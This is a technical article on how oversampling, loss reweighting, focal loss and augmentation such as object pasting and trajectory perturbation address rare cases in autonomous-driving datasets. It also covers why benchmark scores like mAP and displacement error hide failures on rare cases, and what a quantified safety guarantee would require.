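# Data re-balancing and augmentation for rare cases in autonomous driving: methods, evidence and limits

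## Rare cases in driving data and what a guarantee would say

Data re-balancing and augmentation are techniques for training the neural networks in automated vehicles on situations that are rare in recorded driving. Re-balancing changes how much existing examples count in training. Engineers either show the network chosen examples more often than they occur in the data (oversampling) or multiply the penalty for errors on them (reweighting). Augmentation creates extra examples by altering or recombining real ones. Simulators and generative models can also produce examples from scratch, called synthetic data.

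Driving data needs re-balancing and augmentation because most driving is uneventful. A test fleet records millions of examples of cars keeping their lane, but perhaps only a handful of a mattress sliding off a roof rack. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the large set of situations that are each very rare but together make up a meaningful share of driving risk. Researchers often report better scores on these situations, but it is less clear what can be concluded from those scores about a vehicle on the road.

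### One scene, two networks

Perception and prediction are the parts of a driving system that matter most here. Perception detects, classifies and locates objects from sensor data. Prediction forecasts where other road users will move over the next few seconds.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and a woman pushes a stroller out from behind it. The car's cameras record images, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points, some on the woman and a few on the stroller. From this data, the perception network produces a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading, speed and confidence score. One box is an adult 14 metres ahead, walking left. If the network also detects the stroller, another box appears just in front of her. The system then links boxes over time into tracks. The prediction network takes these tracks, and usually a map,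 and returns several possible paths for each road user. For example, the woman might stop at the edge of the van or continue across the lane. A planner then chooses the car's own path. If the perception network misses the stroller, the prediction network can't forecast where it will go.

*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset from six American cities. In its forecasting task, a network receives five seconds of observed movement and predicts the next six. The score covers only road users whom the sensors tracked for all eleven seconds, so it would leave out a woman who came out from behind a van one second before the forecast began.

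Some newer systems are not divided into parts. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a shift in research towards end-to-end networks, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. These networks also learn from recorded driving, so they too have few rare examples to learn from.

### Why average loss favours the common case

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make its average error small. A loss function $\ell$ gives each training example a number, larger for worse answers, and the quantity to minimise over $n$ examples is

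$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the sensor data or track, $y_i$ the correct answer and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's answer. Now split the examples into one rare situation with frequency $p$ and everything else:

$$L = p\,L_{\text{rare}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}}.$$

The rare situation has weight $p$ in the average training loss. Suppose $p$ is 0.0003 and the network has a loss of 10 on the rare situation, where it fails badly, and 0.1 elsewhere, where it does well. The rare situation then adds 0.003 to the average and the rest adds about 0.1. Eliminating the failure would lower the average by as much as a 3 per cent improvement on ordinary traffic. Failure on the rare situation therefore adds little to the training objective. This does not prove that the rare situation goes unlearned, since a large network may have the capacity to do well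 on both.

Xu and colleagues automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for construction zones, debris, cut-ins, unusual vehicles and similar scenes that met set criteria. Only 6,888 miles qualified, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept some 30 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent of the total, a frequency of 0.0003. This figure depends on the criteria, and a search by criteria finds only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought to describe.

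### How uneven the data are

Much of the research uses nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 23 annotated object classes and reports a ratio of about 10,000 to 1 between the most and least common. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) reports a ratio of 1,670 to 1 for a set of 18 classes, and 2,500 to 1 for the 26 classes it uses from Argoverse 2. Even among the classes that researchers routinely score, annotated cars outnumber bicycles 41.5 to 1 in the nuScenes training data, according to *GA-EIRFS* (2026), which proposes a way to sample rare classes in lidar detection.

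The imbalance on ordinary roads is probably steeper than this, because Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand to include ambulances, animals and jaywalkers, and Wilson and colleagues also chose scenes with under-represented objects.

Benchmarks have often left out rare classes. The early KITTI and Waymo benchmarks defined only three detection classes (car, pedestrian and cyclist), according to *VERIA* (2026). The standard nuScenes test covers ten, after its makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. As a result, strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances don't count towards the score. Children do, but within a "pedestrian" class that consists overwhelmingly of adults.

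### Rare, hard and absent

People use "rare case", "edge case" and "hard case" loosely, but the differences matter because extra data helps with some of these cases and not with others.

Strollers are a rare class because driving data contain few of them. More examples should help if they vary. *VERIA* notes that rare categories often include several sub-types that differ considerably in appearance and size, so adding different strollers should help more than duplicating one.

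A flatbed truck with its loading ramp down is a rare form of a common class. It is labeled "vehicle", and vehicles are plentiful, so class counts don't show that such trucks are rare. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, by Waymo researchers Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), gives pedestrians in Halloween costumes as another example. More data helps here too, but somebody has to find the examples first, without a label to search by.

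A pedestrian almost entirely hidden behind a van is a hard case even if the data contain thousands of them, because the sensors capture too little to determine what is there. Jiang and colleagues similarly distinguish error on rare objects, which comes from too little data and can be reduced, from error on distant or heavily hidden objects, which comes from ambiguity in the scene. More of the same data does not remove that ambiguity, but a second sensor, a better viewpoint or slowing down might.

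An absent case has no examples in the training data. Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021) note in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* that the public datasets used for forecasting contain no fatal collisions. Re-balancing cannot help with absent cases because there are no examples to repeat or reweight. New recordings can help, and so can synthetic data if someone has thought of the case and can produce convincing examples of it.

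Whether a case is rare or absent depends on the dataset. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank, 2025) defines an edge case as one that is rare relative to a reference set of known scenarios. Wilson and colleagues found that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, so a moped can be rare for a system trained in Detroit but routine for one trained in Miami.

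Rare cases and hard cases overlap only partly. *GA-EIRFS* compared how rare each of the ten nuScenes classes is with how well lidar can observe it. A bicycle gets 16.9 lidar points on average, a car 98.1 and a trailer 240.3. The rank correlation between rarity and difficulty across the classes was only 0.16, although ten classes are too few to rule out a stronger link. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which concerns urban navigation rather than car driving, found that 24 per cent of hard episodes were rare and 14 per cent of rare episodes were hard. About 5 per cent of all episodes were hard, so a rare episode was roughly three times as likely as an average one to be hard, though the model had no special trouble with most rare episodes.

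That last study defined "hard" by the model's error, which is common practice but not quite the same as measuring ambiguity in the scene. A model can do badly on a clear view of an object merely because its training data contained too few examples of that object.

### What the scores measure, and what they hide

The usual score for detection is average precision (AP). A detector attaches a confidence to every box, and its user chooses a threshold below which boxes are discarded. Each threshold gives a precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, and a recall, the share of real objects found. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, and mAP is its mean over classes.

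In nuScenes a box counts as right if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground plane. The benchmark repeats the calculation for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C||D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d},$$

with $C$ the set of classes and $D$ the four distances. It ignores the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 per cent, and a class that never gets above that floor scores zero. It also leaves out objects with no lidar or radar return at all, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains. The fully hidden pedestrian, the hardest case there is, therefore costs a detector nothing.

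An average over classes can hide a total failure on one of them. A detector with an AP of 70 on nine classes and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 63. If the nine improve to 72 and the tenth stays at 0, the mean rises to 64.8. Merging classes can hide the failure even from per-class scores. If a test labels 990 adults and 10 children as "pedestrian", a detector that finds 960 of the adults and none of the children has a pedestrian recall of 96 per cent.

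Real results look much like this. Caesar and colleagues compared PointPillars, a lidar detector, with MonoDIS, which uses only camera images:

| Class | PointPillars AP | MonoDIS AP |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Construction vehicle | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Mean of all ten classes | 30.5 | 30.4 |

The lidar detector and MonoDIS have about the same mean score, but the lidar detector almost never earns credit for a bicycle. This is partly because bicycles are rare, but they are also thin and return few lidar points, and many of those in the data are parked and half hidden away from the road. Counting only boxes on roads and sidewalks raised the lidar detector's bicycle AP to about 30. MonoDIS also sampled rare classes more heavily in training, but it used a different sensor, so we cannot tell from the table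 how much the sampling contributed. Classes outside the standard ten can score even lower. Peri and colleagues recorded an AP of 0.1 for both children and strollers from a detector that scored 82.4 on cars.

Displacement error measures the accuracy of a prediction as the distance between where a road user was forecast to be and where they went. Average displacement error is the mean of that distance over all the time steps of the forecast, and final displacement error is the distance at the last step. Forecasting models usually produce several paths, often six, and the benchmark scores only the one closest to the true path. A model therefore gets full credit for including the right path, even if it rated that path the least likely. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast path ended within 2 metres of the true endpoint.

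Average forecast error can also hide poor performance on rare cases. Suppose that 998 of 1,000 road users walk or drive straight on and two swerve into the car's lane. If the forecasts are off by 0.5 metres for the 998 and by 12 metres for the two, the average error is 0.52 metres. If a new model reduces the error to 0.45 metres for the 998 but increases it to 20 metres for the two, the average falls to 0.49 metres even though the forecasts that matter most have got worse. Makansi and colleagues criticised the field for this problem in 2021. They wrote that average errors looked promising, but that simple scenes dominated both training and test data, and that straight-line extrapolation handled the large majority of scenes in a popular pedestrian dataset.

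Even on scenes chosen for being difficult, a small displacement error does not show that a planned path is safe. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined planned paths for the car itself, rather than forecasts of other road users, in 151 difficult Waymo scenes. They checked whether each path introduced a danger that the expert driver's path did not. Of the three planners tested, the one with the lowest displacement error, 2.44 metres, introduced at least one such danger in 65 per cent of scenes. The one with the highest error, 2.62 metres, did so in 51 per cent. The errors are close together, and the percentages are not crash rates, because annotators were told to flag every plausible threat. The ranking can reverse in this way because displacement error doesn't take into account what the path deviates towards, so a path half a metre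 off towards the kerb has the same error as one half a metre off towards a cyclist.

### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee, in the sense that matters for safety, is a justified bound on how often a system behaves unacceptably over a stated set of conditions. It has four parts. An invented example for a perception system might run: on dry city streets in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h (the conditions), the system fails to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres for more than half a second (the unacceptable behaviour) in at most one encounter in 10,000 (the rate), and the evidence supports this at 95 per cent confidence. In symbols,

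$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\,B(x)\,] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ describes the encounters that arise under the stated conditions, $B(x)$ means that the system behaves unacceptably in encounter $x$, $\varepsilon$ is the rate and $\delta$ is 0.05 in the example. Confidence comes in because any test is finite, and a poor system can have a lucky run. At 95 per cent, the method of testing would yield a false bound no more than five times in a hundred.

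For vehicles, the conditions usually start from the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is meant to drive. If these conditions are divided too coarsely, a guarantee can hide rare failures. If people with strollers make up one pedestrian encounter in 20,000, the system in the example could miss all of them and still stay within its bound, because a guarantee over all pedestrians is an average, as mAP is. A guarantee for people with strollers requires a separate bound and enough encounters with them to support it.

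A typical research result, by comparison, is that AP on strollers rose from 10 to 30. This is useful because it shows that the new detector handled strollers better than the old one on one fixed set of recordings, but it does not give a rate of failure on the road. AP summarises many confidence thresholds, while a vehicle has to run at one. It treats a miss at 40 metres like a miss at 5, and each frame as a separate test, though missing a stroller in one frame and detecting it in the next may do no harm. AP can also make a detector look worse than it would be on the road, since it counts a stroller detected as an adult as a missed stroller, though the car would probably brake for either. And if the recordings contain no double stroller, an improvement on them does not measure how the detector handles one.

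Regulators do not require a numerical bound of this kind either. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations vehicle-rules forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, chiefly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The January draft, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, also required safety "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests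 with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can include a numerical bound in its safety case, but "unreasonable" is not a rate, so whoever writes the safety case would have to translate it into one for a situation such as a child behind a parked van.

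## How oversampling, reweighting and augmentation change training

The training program takes a batch of a few frames, computes the network's loss on them and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs. An engineer who wants strollers to have more influence on training can change how often frames with strollers appear (oversampling), how much errors on strollers count (reweighting), or what the frames contain (augmentation).

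### Showing rare frames more often

Repeat factor sampling is a common form of oversampling. *LVIS* (2019), which introduced a dataset of everyday photographs with more than a thousand object categories, describes the procedure. For each category $c$, let $f_c$ be the share of training images that contain at least one example of it, and choose a threshold $t$. The category's repeat factor is

$$r_c = \max\left(1, \sqrt{t/f_c}\right).$$

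A category that appears in at least a share $t$ of the images has a factor of 1, which means no oversampling. Below $t$, the factor grows as the category gets rarer. Oversampling can only repeat whole images, so each image takes the largest factor among its categories.

Suppose strollers appear in ten of a million driving frames, so $f$ is 0.00001, and $t$ is 0.001. Then $t/f$ is 100 and its square root is 10, so each of the ten frames is shown ten times per epoch, for a hundred showings in total. This raises strollers from one showing in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. The square root makes the correction partial, since bringing strollers up to the threshold would take a hundred repeats of each frame.

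The hundred showings still come from ten frames, and possibly from fewer than ten scenes. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so ten of them could cover about five seconds of one woman pushing one stroller. Repeating those frames trains the network harder to get them right, which it may do by learning what strollers look like or by learning to recognize the street corner behind this one. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) gives this risk of overfitting to duplicates as a reason to prefer reweighting.

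Later versions of the rule change how the factor depends on rarity. *Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection* (Yaman, Mahmud and Liu, 2023) replaces $f_c$ with the geometric mean of the class's share of images and its share of boxes. If strollers and traffic cones appear in the same number of frames, but strollers appear singly and cones in rows of ten, the original rule gives both the same factor. With the geometric mean, the strollers' factor is about 1.8 times the cones'. *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training* (Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar quantity into an exponential function, so that the factor rises much faster for the rarest classes. *GA-EIRFS* then raises the exponent for classes that lidar observes poorly. In nuScenes, bicycles and trailers have factors of 2.58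 and 2.06 under the exponential rule. The lidar adjustment raises these to 5.61 and 2.63, with the larger increase for bicycles because they return far fewer points.

Class-balanced sampling gives every class an equal quota of frames. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, applied it to the 28,130 annotated lidar frames in the nuScenes training set. They counted the frames containing each of the ten classes, and the counts add up to 128,106. For each class, they then drew a tenth of that total, 12,810 frames, at random from the frames containing it. The car quota covers fewer than half of the 27,558 frames with cars, while the bicycle quota uses each of the 6,263 frames with bicycles about twice. Together the ten quotas make a training set of 128,100 frames, many of them duplicates.

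The balance between objects changed much less than the equal quotas suggest. Zhu and colleagues counted about 44 labelled cars for every labelled bicycle before the sampling and about 34 after it. Frames with a bicycle usually contain cars too, so repeating those frames also repeats the cars. The average number of cars per frame even rose slightly, from 14.7 to 15.3. *GA-EIRFS* has the same limitation because it also repeats whole frames, including their common objects and background.

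Oversampling repeats frames without altering them, so every repeat is as realistic as the original. But it relies on the assumption that the few rare examples resemble the ones the vehicle will meet. If all ten stroller frames show single strollers in dry weather, that assumption fails for a double stroller under a rain cover, no matter how large the repeat factor is.

### Making errors on rare cases cost more

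Reweighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies each example's loss by a factor $w_i$:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Multiplying a frame's loss by ten contributes as much to the total loss over an epoch as showing the frame ten times, but the network takes one large step instead of ten smaller ones spread over the epoch. A factor can also apply to a single bounding box, so an engineer can raise the penalty for missing a stroller without raising it for the cars in the same frame, whereas repeating the frame raises both.

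The simplest rule makes the factor inversely proportional to the number of examples in the class. With 10 strollers and 1,000,000 cars, an error on one stroller then adds as much to the loss as the same error on 100,000 cars. If an annotator has labelled a shopping trolley as a stroller, that mistake gets the same factor. Developers often soften the rule by using the square root of the class count, which reduces the ratio between the two factors from 100,000 to about 316.

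Cui and colleagues derived an intermediate rule from the idea that examples overlap. The thousandth silver hatchback adds less to a dataset than the first. Suppose a class has $N$ distinct appearances and each example shows one of them. If the first $n-1$ examples cover $E_{n-1}$ appearances on average, the next example repeats a covered one with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and otherwise adds a new one. Hence

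$$E_n = E_{n-1} + \left(1 - \frac{E_{n-1}}{N}\right) = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Starting from $E_1 = 1$, this adds up to

$$E_n = 1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}.$$

$E_n$ is the effective number of examples in a class, and the factor for the class is its inverse, $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^n)$. At $\beta = 0$, every class has a factor of 1, so there is no reweighting. As $\beta$ approaches 1, examples stop overlapping and the rule approaches inverse-frequency weighting.

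With $\beta = 0.9999$, which corresponds to 10,000 distinct appearances, ten strollers have an effective number of 9.996 because they hardly overlap. A million cars have an effective number of 10,000 because they cover all the distinct appearances. The factors are therefore about 0.1 and 0.0001, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Cui and colleagues then rescale the factors to add up to the number of classes, which keeps the total loss at about its usual size. With only these two classes, the factors become 1.998 and 0.002.

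If errors on strollers and cars are equally large on average, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Factor for one stroller relative to one car | All cars relative to all strollers in the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Inverse square root | 316 | 316 to 1 |
| Effective number, $\beta = 0.9999$ | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Inverse frequency | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |

The effective-number rule assumes that examples are drawn independently from the class. Ten frames of the same stroller violate this assumption, because they show roughly one appearance but count as almost ten in the formula. Cui and colleagues also use one value of $\beta$ for all classes in a dataset, because they have no good way to estimate $N$ for each class. A single value suits driving data poorly, since traffic cones look much alike while construction vehicles range from excavators to cranes.

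Focal loss weights examples by how badly the network currently does on them. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for a different imbalance, between objects and empty space. Many detectors check a dense grid of candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain nothing. In *SECOND* (2018), which describes a lidar detector, Yan, Mao and Li report about 70,000 candidates per frame, of which only four to six match each real object. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer for a candidate, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$, and the focal loss is

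$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

Lin and colleagues settled on $\gamma = 2$. This makes the loss 100 times lower for a candidate with $p = 0.9$ and four times lower for one with $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.1$, where the network is badly wrong, the loss falls by only 19 per cent.

Suppose a frame has 70,000 empty candidates, each with $p = 0.99$, and five candidates on a missed pedestrian, each with $p = 0.1$. Under the ordinary loss, the empty candidates contribute a total of about 700 and the pedestrian candidates 11.5, so training mostly raises the network's confidence about empty space. Under focal loss, the empty candidates contribute 0.07 and the pedestrian candidates 9.3.

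Focal loss does not depend on how many strollers are in the data. A stroller that the network already classifies with $p = 0.95$ has almost no influence on training, while a half-hidden car may keep nearly its full loss even though cars are common. Focal loss therefore helps a rare class only while the network does badly on it. To account for rarity as well, developers multiply the focal loss by a class factor. Cui and colleagues use the effective-number factor.

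Focal loss gives more relative weight to examples with large losses, but a loss can be large because the label is wrong rather than because the network has something to learn. Yan and colleagues noticed that their network detected some distant or heavily occluded cars that are not labeled in the KITTI dataset. If such a car is in the training set, a correct detection counts as a confident mistake, and focal loss leaves its penalty almost intact while shrinking the losses on examples the network already classifies well.

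Worst-group objectives put the weight on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss, and logit adjustment shifts the class scores according to class frequency.

### Flipping, rotating and scaling

Augmentation replaces an example $(x, y)$ with an altered one, $(T(x), T'(y))$, where $T$ changes the sensor data and $T'$ changes the label to match. This assumes that the new label is right for the new data and that the sensors could have recorded something like the new data on a real road.

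Lidar augmentation usually transforms the whole frame, moving the bounding boxes with the points. Zhu and colleagues mirrored the point cloud at random, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees about the vertical axis, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05 and shifted it by up to 0.2 metres. Yan and colleagues used the same scaling range but rotated the cloud by up to 45 degrees. Rotating a whole scan about the sensor is close to harmless, because every object stays at the same distance with the same side towards the sensor.

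Rotating one object within the scan is riskier because it can produce a scan that no sensor would record, even though the label is still correct. Lidar records only the surfaces that face it. Yan and colleagues also rotated individual objects in place by up to 90 degrees. A parked car turned that far has points on a side the laser could not have reached and none on the side that now faces the sensor.

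Mirroring generally suits detection, because a mirrored car still looks like a car. It causes problems for a forecasting network meant for American roads, because a mirrored Boston street has traffic on the left, as in Singapore, and half of the training examples would show people driving on the wrong side. Mirroring can also cause errors in detecting traffic signs, because a mirrored left-turn arrow is a right-turn arrow and needs a different label.

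Scaling an adult 1.75 metres tall by up to 5 per cent either way produces an adult between 1.66 and 1.84 metres tall, not a child. Scaling by a factor of 0.6 would give a child's height but keep the adult's proportions and posture.

Developers also alter camera images by adding noise or changing the colours, brightness or apparent weather. Darkening a daytime image is an easy way to imitate night, but the cars in it still have their headlights off and wet roads reflect no street lamps.

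### Pasting objects into other scenes

Yan and colleagues introduced ground-truth sampling, which pastes labelled objects from one lidar frame into another. Before training, a program copies the points and box of every labelled object in the training frames into a database. During training, it adds several randomly chosen objects from the database to the current frame and removes any pasted object that overlaps another. Zhu and colleagues set how many objects of each class to paste, for example two cars, six bicycles and seven buses per frame, and left out objects with fewer than five points.

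Pasting can add a bicycle to a frame without adding the cars that stood around it, whereas resampling repeats the whole frame. *LVIS Challenge Track Technical Report 1st Place Solution* (2021) describes the same difference for photographs, with repeat factor sampling as resampling of images and copy-paste as resampling of objects. In *Real-Aug*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a detector's grid each nuScenes class fills, relative to the background. Pasting raised the figure for bicycles 19-fold, from 0.020 to 0.384 per cent, and left cars at about 0.8 per cent. Cars had filled about 40 times as many cells as bicycles, and afterwards they filled about twice as many. A detector trained on such frames may report bicycles that do not exist, because bicycles are far more common in its training data than in real scenes.

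Plain ground-truth sampling pastes an object at the same position relative to the sensor as in its original frame. This keeps the number of points and the visible side correct, but the object may not fit its new surroundings. If the road in the new scene slopes upwards, a pasted bus ends up partly below the surface. If a wall stands between the bus and the sensor, the frame contains laser points from a bus that the wall should have hidden. A collision test does not detect either error.

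Researchers have added checks for these problems. To set the height of objects, Zhu and colleagues fitted a plane to the ground points of each frame and placed the objects on it, while Zhan and colleagues used the average height of the ground under the object. To choose a location, *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) separates ground points from obstacle points and finds where an object fits, and *Real3D-Aug* (2022) distinguishes roads from sidewalks so that each class is placed on a suitable surface.

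Moving an object to a new place requires more care, because lidar points thin out with distance. Zhan and colleagues keep the object at nearly its original distance and turn it so that the sensor sees it from the original angle. In *Multiscale Region-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Object Detection with LiDAR Sensors* (2026), Yang, Yao and Yang move an object that fails the collision test instead of discarding it, and rotate it so that its scanned side still faces the sensor. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024) stores complete three-dimensional shapes, which can be placed anywhere and turned in any direction. Its program sets the shape on the ground, determines which surfaces are hidden behind others, and resamples the points to match the laser's scanning pattern.

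A pasted object can pass every geometric check and still be out of place, such as a cyclist on a closed highway, an example given by Zhan and colleagues. To address this, they change what is pasted as training progresses. Early on, the program pastes a fixed number of objects of every class into every frame. It then gradually shifts towards pasting only classes that the frame already contains, and pastes fewer objects, so that the frames are close to real ones by the end of training.

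Implausible scenes should not necessarily be removed. Cyclists rarely ride on highways, but some do, and a driving system should cope with them. A rule that allows cyclists only where they already appear in the data removes some unrealistic scenes, but also some of the rare situations that the engineer wanted more of.

Camera images have a simpler version. Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, take two random images, resize and perhaps mirror each, and choose some of the objects in one. An outline mask $\alpha$ is 1 on the chosen objects and 0 elsewhere, and the new image is

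$$I = \alpha I_1 + (1-\alpha) I_2.$$

The program then corrects the labels by deleting objects that the pasted ones hide completely and trimming the outlines of those they hide in part. It does not match pasted objects to their surroundings, so giraffes can appear next to soccer players at the wrong relative size.

A camera network for driving has to estimate distance, and apparent size is one of its main clues, so resizing pasted objects can introduce errors into its training data. A pedestrian pasted at twice the original size looks half as far away, and if the label keeps the old distance, the network trains on the wrong distance. Resizing may not matter for networks that only name objects in photographs.

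### Altering recorded movement

Prediction networks learn from tracks, which are harder to alter plausibly than images. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), altered motion must still be consistent with vehicle physics, the map layout and the interaction between road users.

Altering recorded trajectories can easily produce physically impossible motion. If a dataset records a car's position every tenth of a second and a program shifts one position sideways by half a metre without moving its neighbours, the car would have to jump half a metre and back within 0.2 seconds. That implies a sideways acceleration of about 100 metres per second squared, or ten times gravity, while ordinary tyres can manage about one times gravity. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), which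 alters tracks to test forecasting models, therefore changes the underlying acceleration and curvature and recomputes the positions from them, so that a vehicle could drive the resulting path.

Altered tracks also supply examples of recovering from mistakes. A careful driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so recordings of good driving give a network few examples of steering back. In *ChauffeurNet*, a paper from Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that plain imitation was not enough even with 30 million examples. They perturbed the recorded driving and added loss terms that penalise undesirable events.

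*Judge, Then Drive* (2026) alters experts' recorded paths and relabels them as examples of bad driving, so that the network does not learn to imitate them. Its program speeds up a path by 10 to 50 per cent, slows it by 10 to 70 per cent, shifts it into another lane or onto the sidewalk, or bends it into a collision with a nearby object. A simple model of vehicle motion checks that each altered path is physically possible. The method produced 10.9 million altered paths.

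When a recorded scene is altered, it is harder to keep road users' reactions to each other realistic than to keep their motion physically plausible. For example, a recording might show a pedestrian stepping out and a car braking hard. If a program slows the pedestrian so that she is still on the kerb when the car arrives, the car brakes for no reason, and a network trained on the altered scene learns that cars brake this way. Altering only one road user assumes that the others would have done the same thing, which is least true in close encounters.

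Developers can also get more examples from a recording without altering anyone's path. The survey describes a common practice of training a model to forecast surrounding road users that move more than six metres, as well as the designated ones. *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats selected surrounding vehicles as if each were the car being driven, so one recording yields several training examples. The movements are real, but the sensors were on a different car. If a van blocked the sensors' view of a cyclist whom the other driver could see, the example shows that driver swerving, but the cyclist is missing from the data.

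### Frequencies, variation and new content

New content here means an object, shape or behaviour that the recordings do not contain. Sorted by what they change, the methods look like this:

| Method | Changes frequencies | Adds variation around known examples | Adds new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat factor and class-balanced sampling | Yes | No | No |
| Class factors in the loss | In effect, through the loss | No | No |
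| Focal loss | In effect, by difficulty | No | No |
| Flips, rotations and scaling | No, if applied to every frame | Yes | No |
| Pasting objects | Yes | Yes, in surroundings and position | New combinations of known objects |
| Perturbed trajectories | Only if applied selectively | Yes | Sometimes, by a written rule |

Oversampling and augmentation are often more useful together. Flipping every frame leaves strollers as rare as before, a point Ahmed and colleagues make about augmentation in general. Showing ten stroller frames ten times each only repeats the same images. If the program also changes the frame at random each time, the network trains on a hundred different versions, although they still show the same strollers pushed by the same people.

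Pasting goes somewhat further because it can create combinations that the recordings may not contain, such as a stroller from one street beside a bus from another. The pasted objects still come from a database, so *VERIA* describes their variety as limited by what is stored there. *VERIA* instead uses generative models to make new objects, such as different kinds of construction vehicle. Other forms of synthetic data also make new objects. The forced collisions in *Judge, Then Drive* are new too, but only because someone decided that collisions were missing and wrote a rule to produce them.

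Like re-balancing, most augmentation cannot produce a case that is missing from the training data. If no frame contains a double stroller, the database used for ground-truth sampling has none either, and mirroring or stretching a single stroller does not turn it into a double one.

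## Theory: what changing the training distribution can and cannot achieve

Importance weighting, a method from statistics, gives an exact justification for re-balancing. It shows how training on one mix of situations can replace training on another, and why this does not work for situations that the training data cannot contain.

### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose a developer has recordings from Detroit and wants a detector for Miami, where motorcycles and mopeds are about 15 times as frequent. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability density of sensor data $x$ with correct answer $y$ in Detroit, and $q(x,y)$ the density in Miami. The developer wants a low average loss under $q$ but only has examples drawn from $p$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the standard derivation, which multiplies and divides by $p$:

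$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int \ell\, q = \int \ell\,\frac{q}{p}\,p = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right].$$

If each Detroit example gets the factor $w = q/p$, the weighted loss in Detroit has the same expected value as the plain loss in Miami. If mopeds appear in 0.1 per cent of Detroit frames and 1.5 per cent of Miami frames, for example, frames with a moped get a factor of 15 and all others a factor of 0.986. This assumes that the cities differ only in how common mopeds are, so that a Miami moped looks like a Detroit one.

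Developers rarely re-balance data to match a real city. If they weight strollers 1,000 times as heavily as cars, they in effect train for an imaginary road with 1,000 times as many strollers per car. That can be sensible, because missing a stroller is so serious, but a low average loss on the imaginary road does not measure how often the system would fail on a real one.

The identity holds for expected values, but averages over a finite dataset can differ greatly from them. If ten strollers carry as much weight as a million cars, half of the weighted loss depends on ten examples. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to limit large weights. The first raises the ratio $q/p$ to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The second replaces it with $q/((1-\lambda)p + \lambda q)$, which is at most $1/\lambda$. A ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 under the first with $\lambda = 0.5$, and about 10 under the second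 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Both make training more stable, but the weighted loss no longer matches the intended mix. The inverse-square-root rule for class factors is the first method with $\lambda = 0.5$ and equal class shares as the target.

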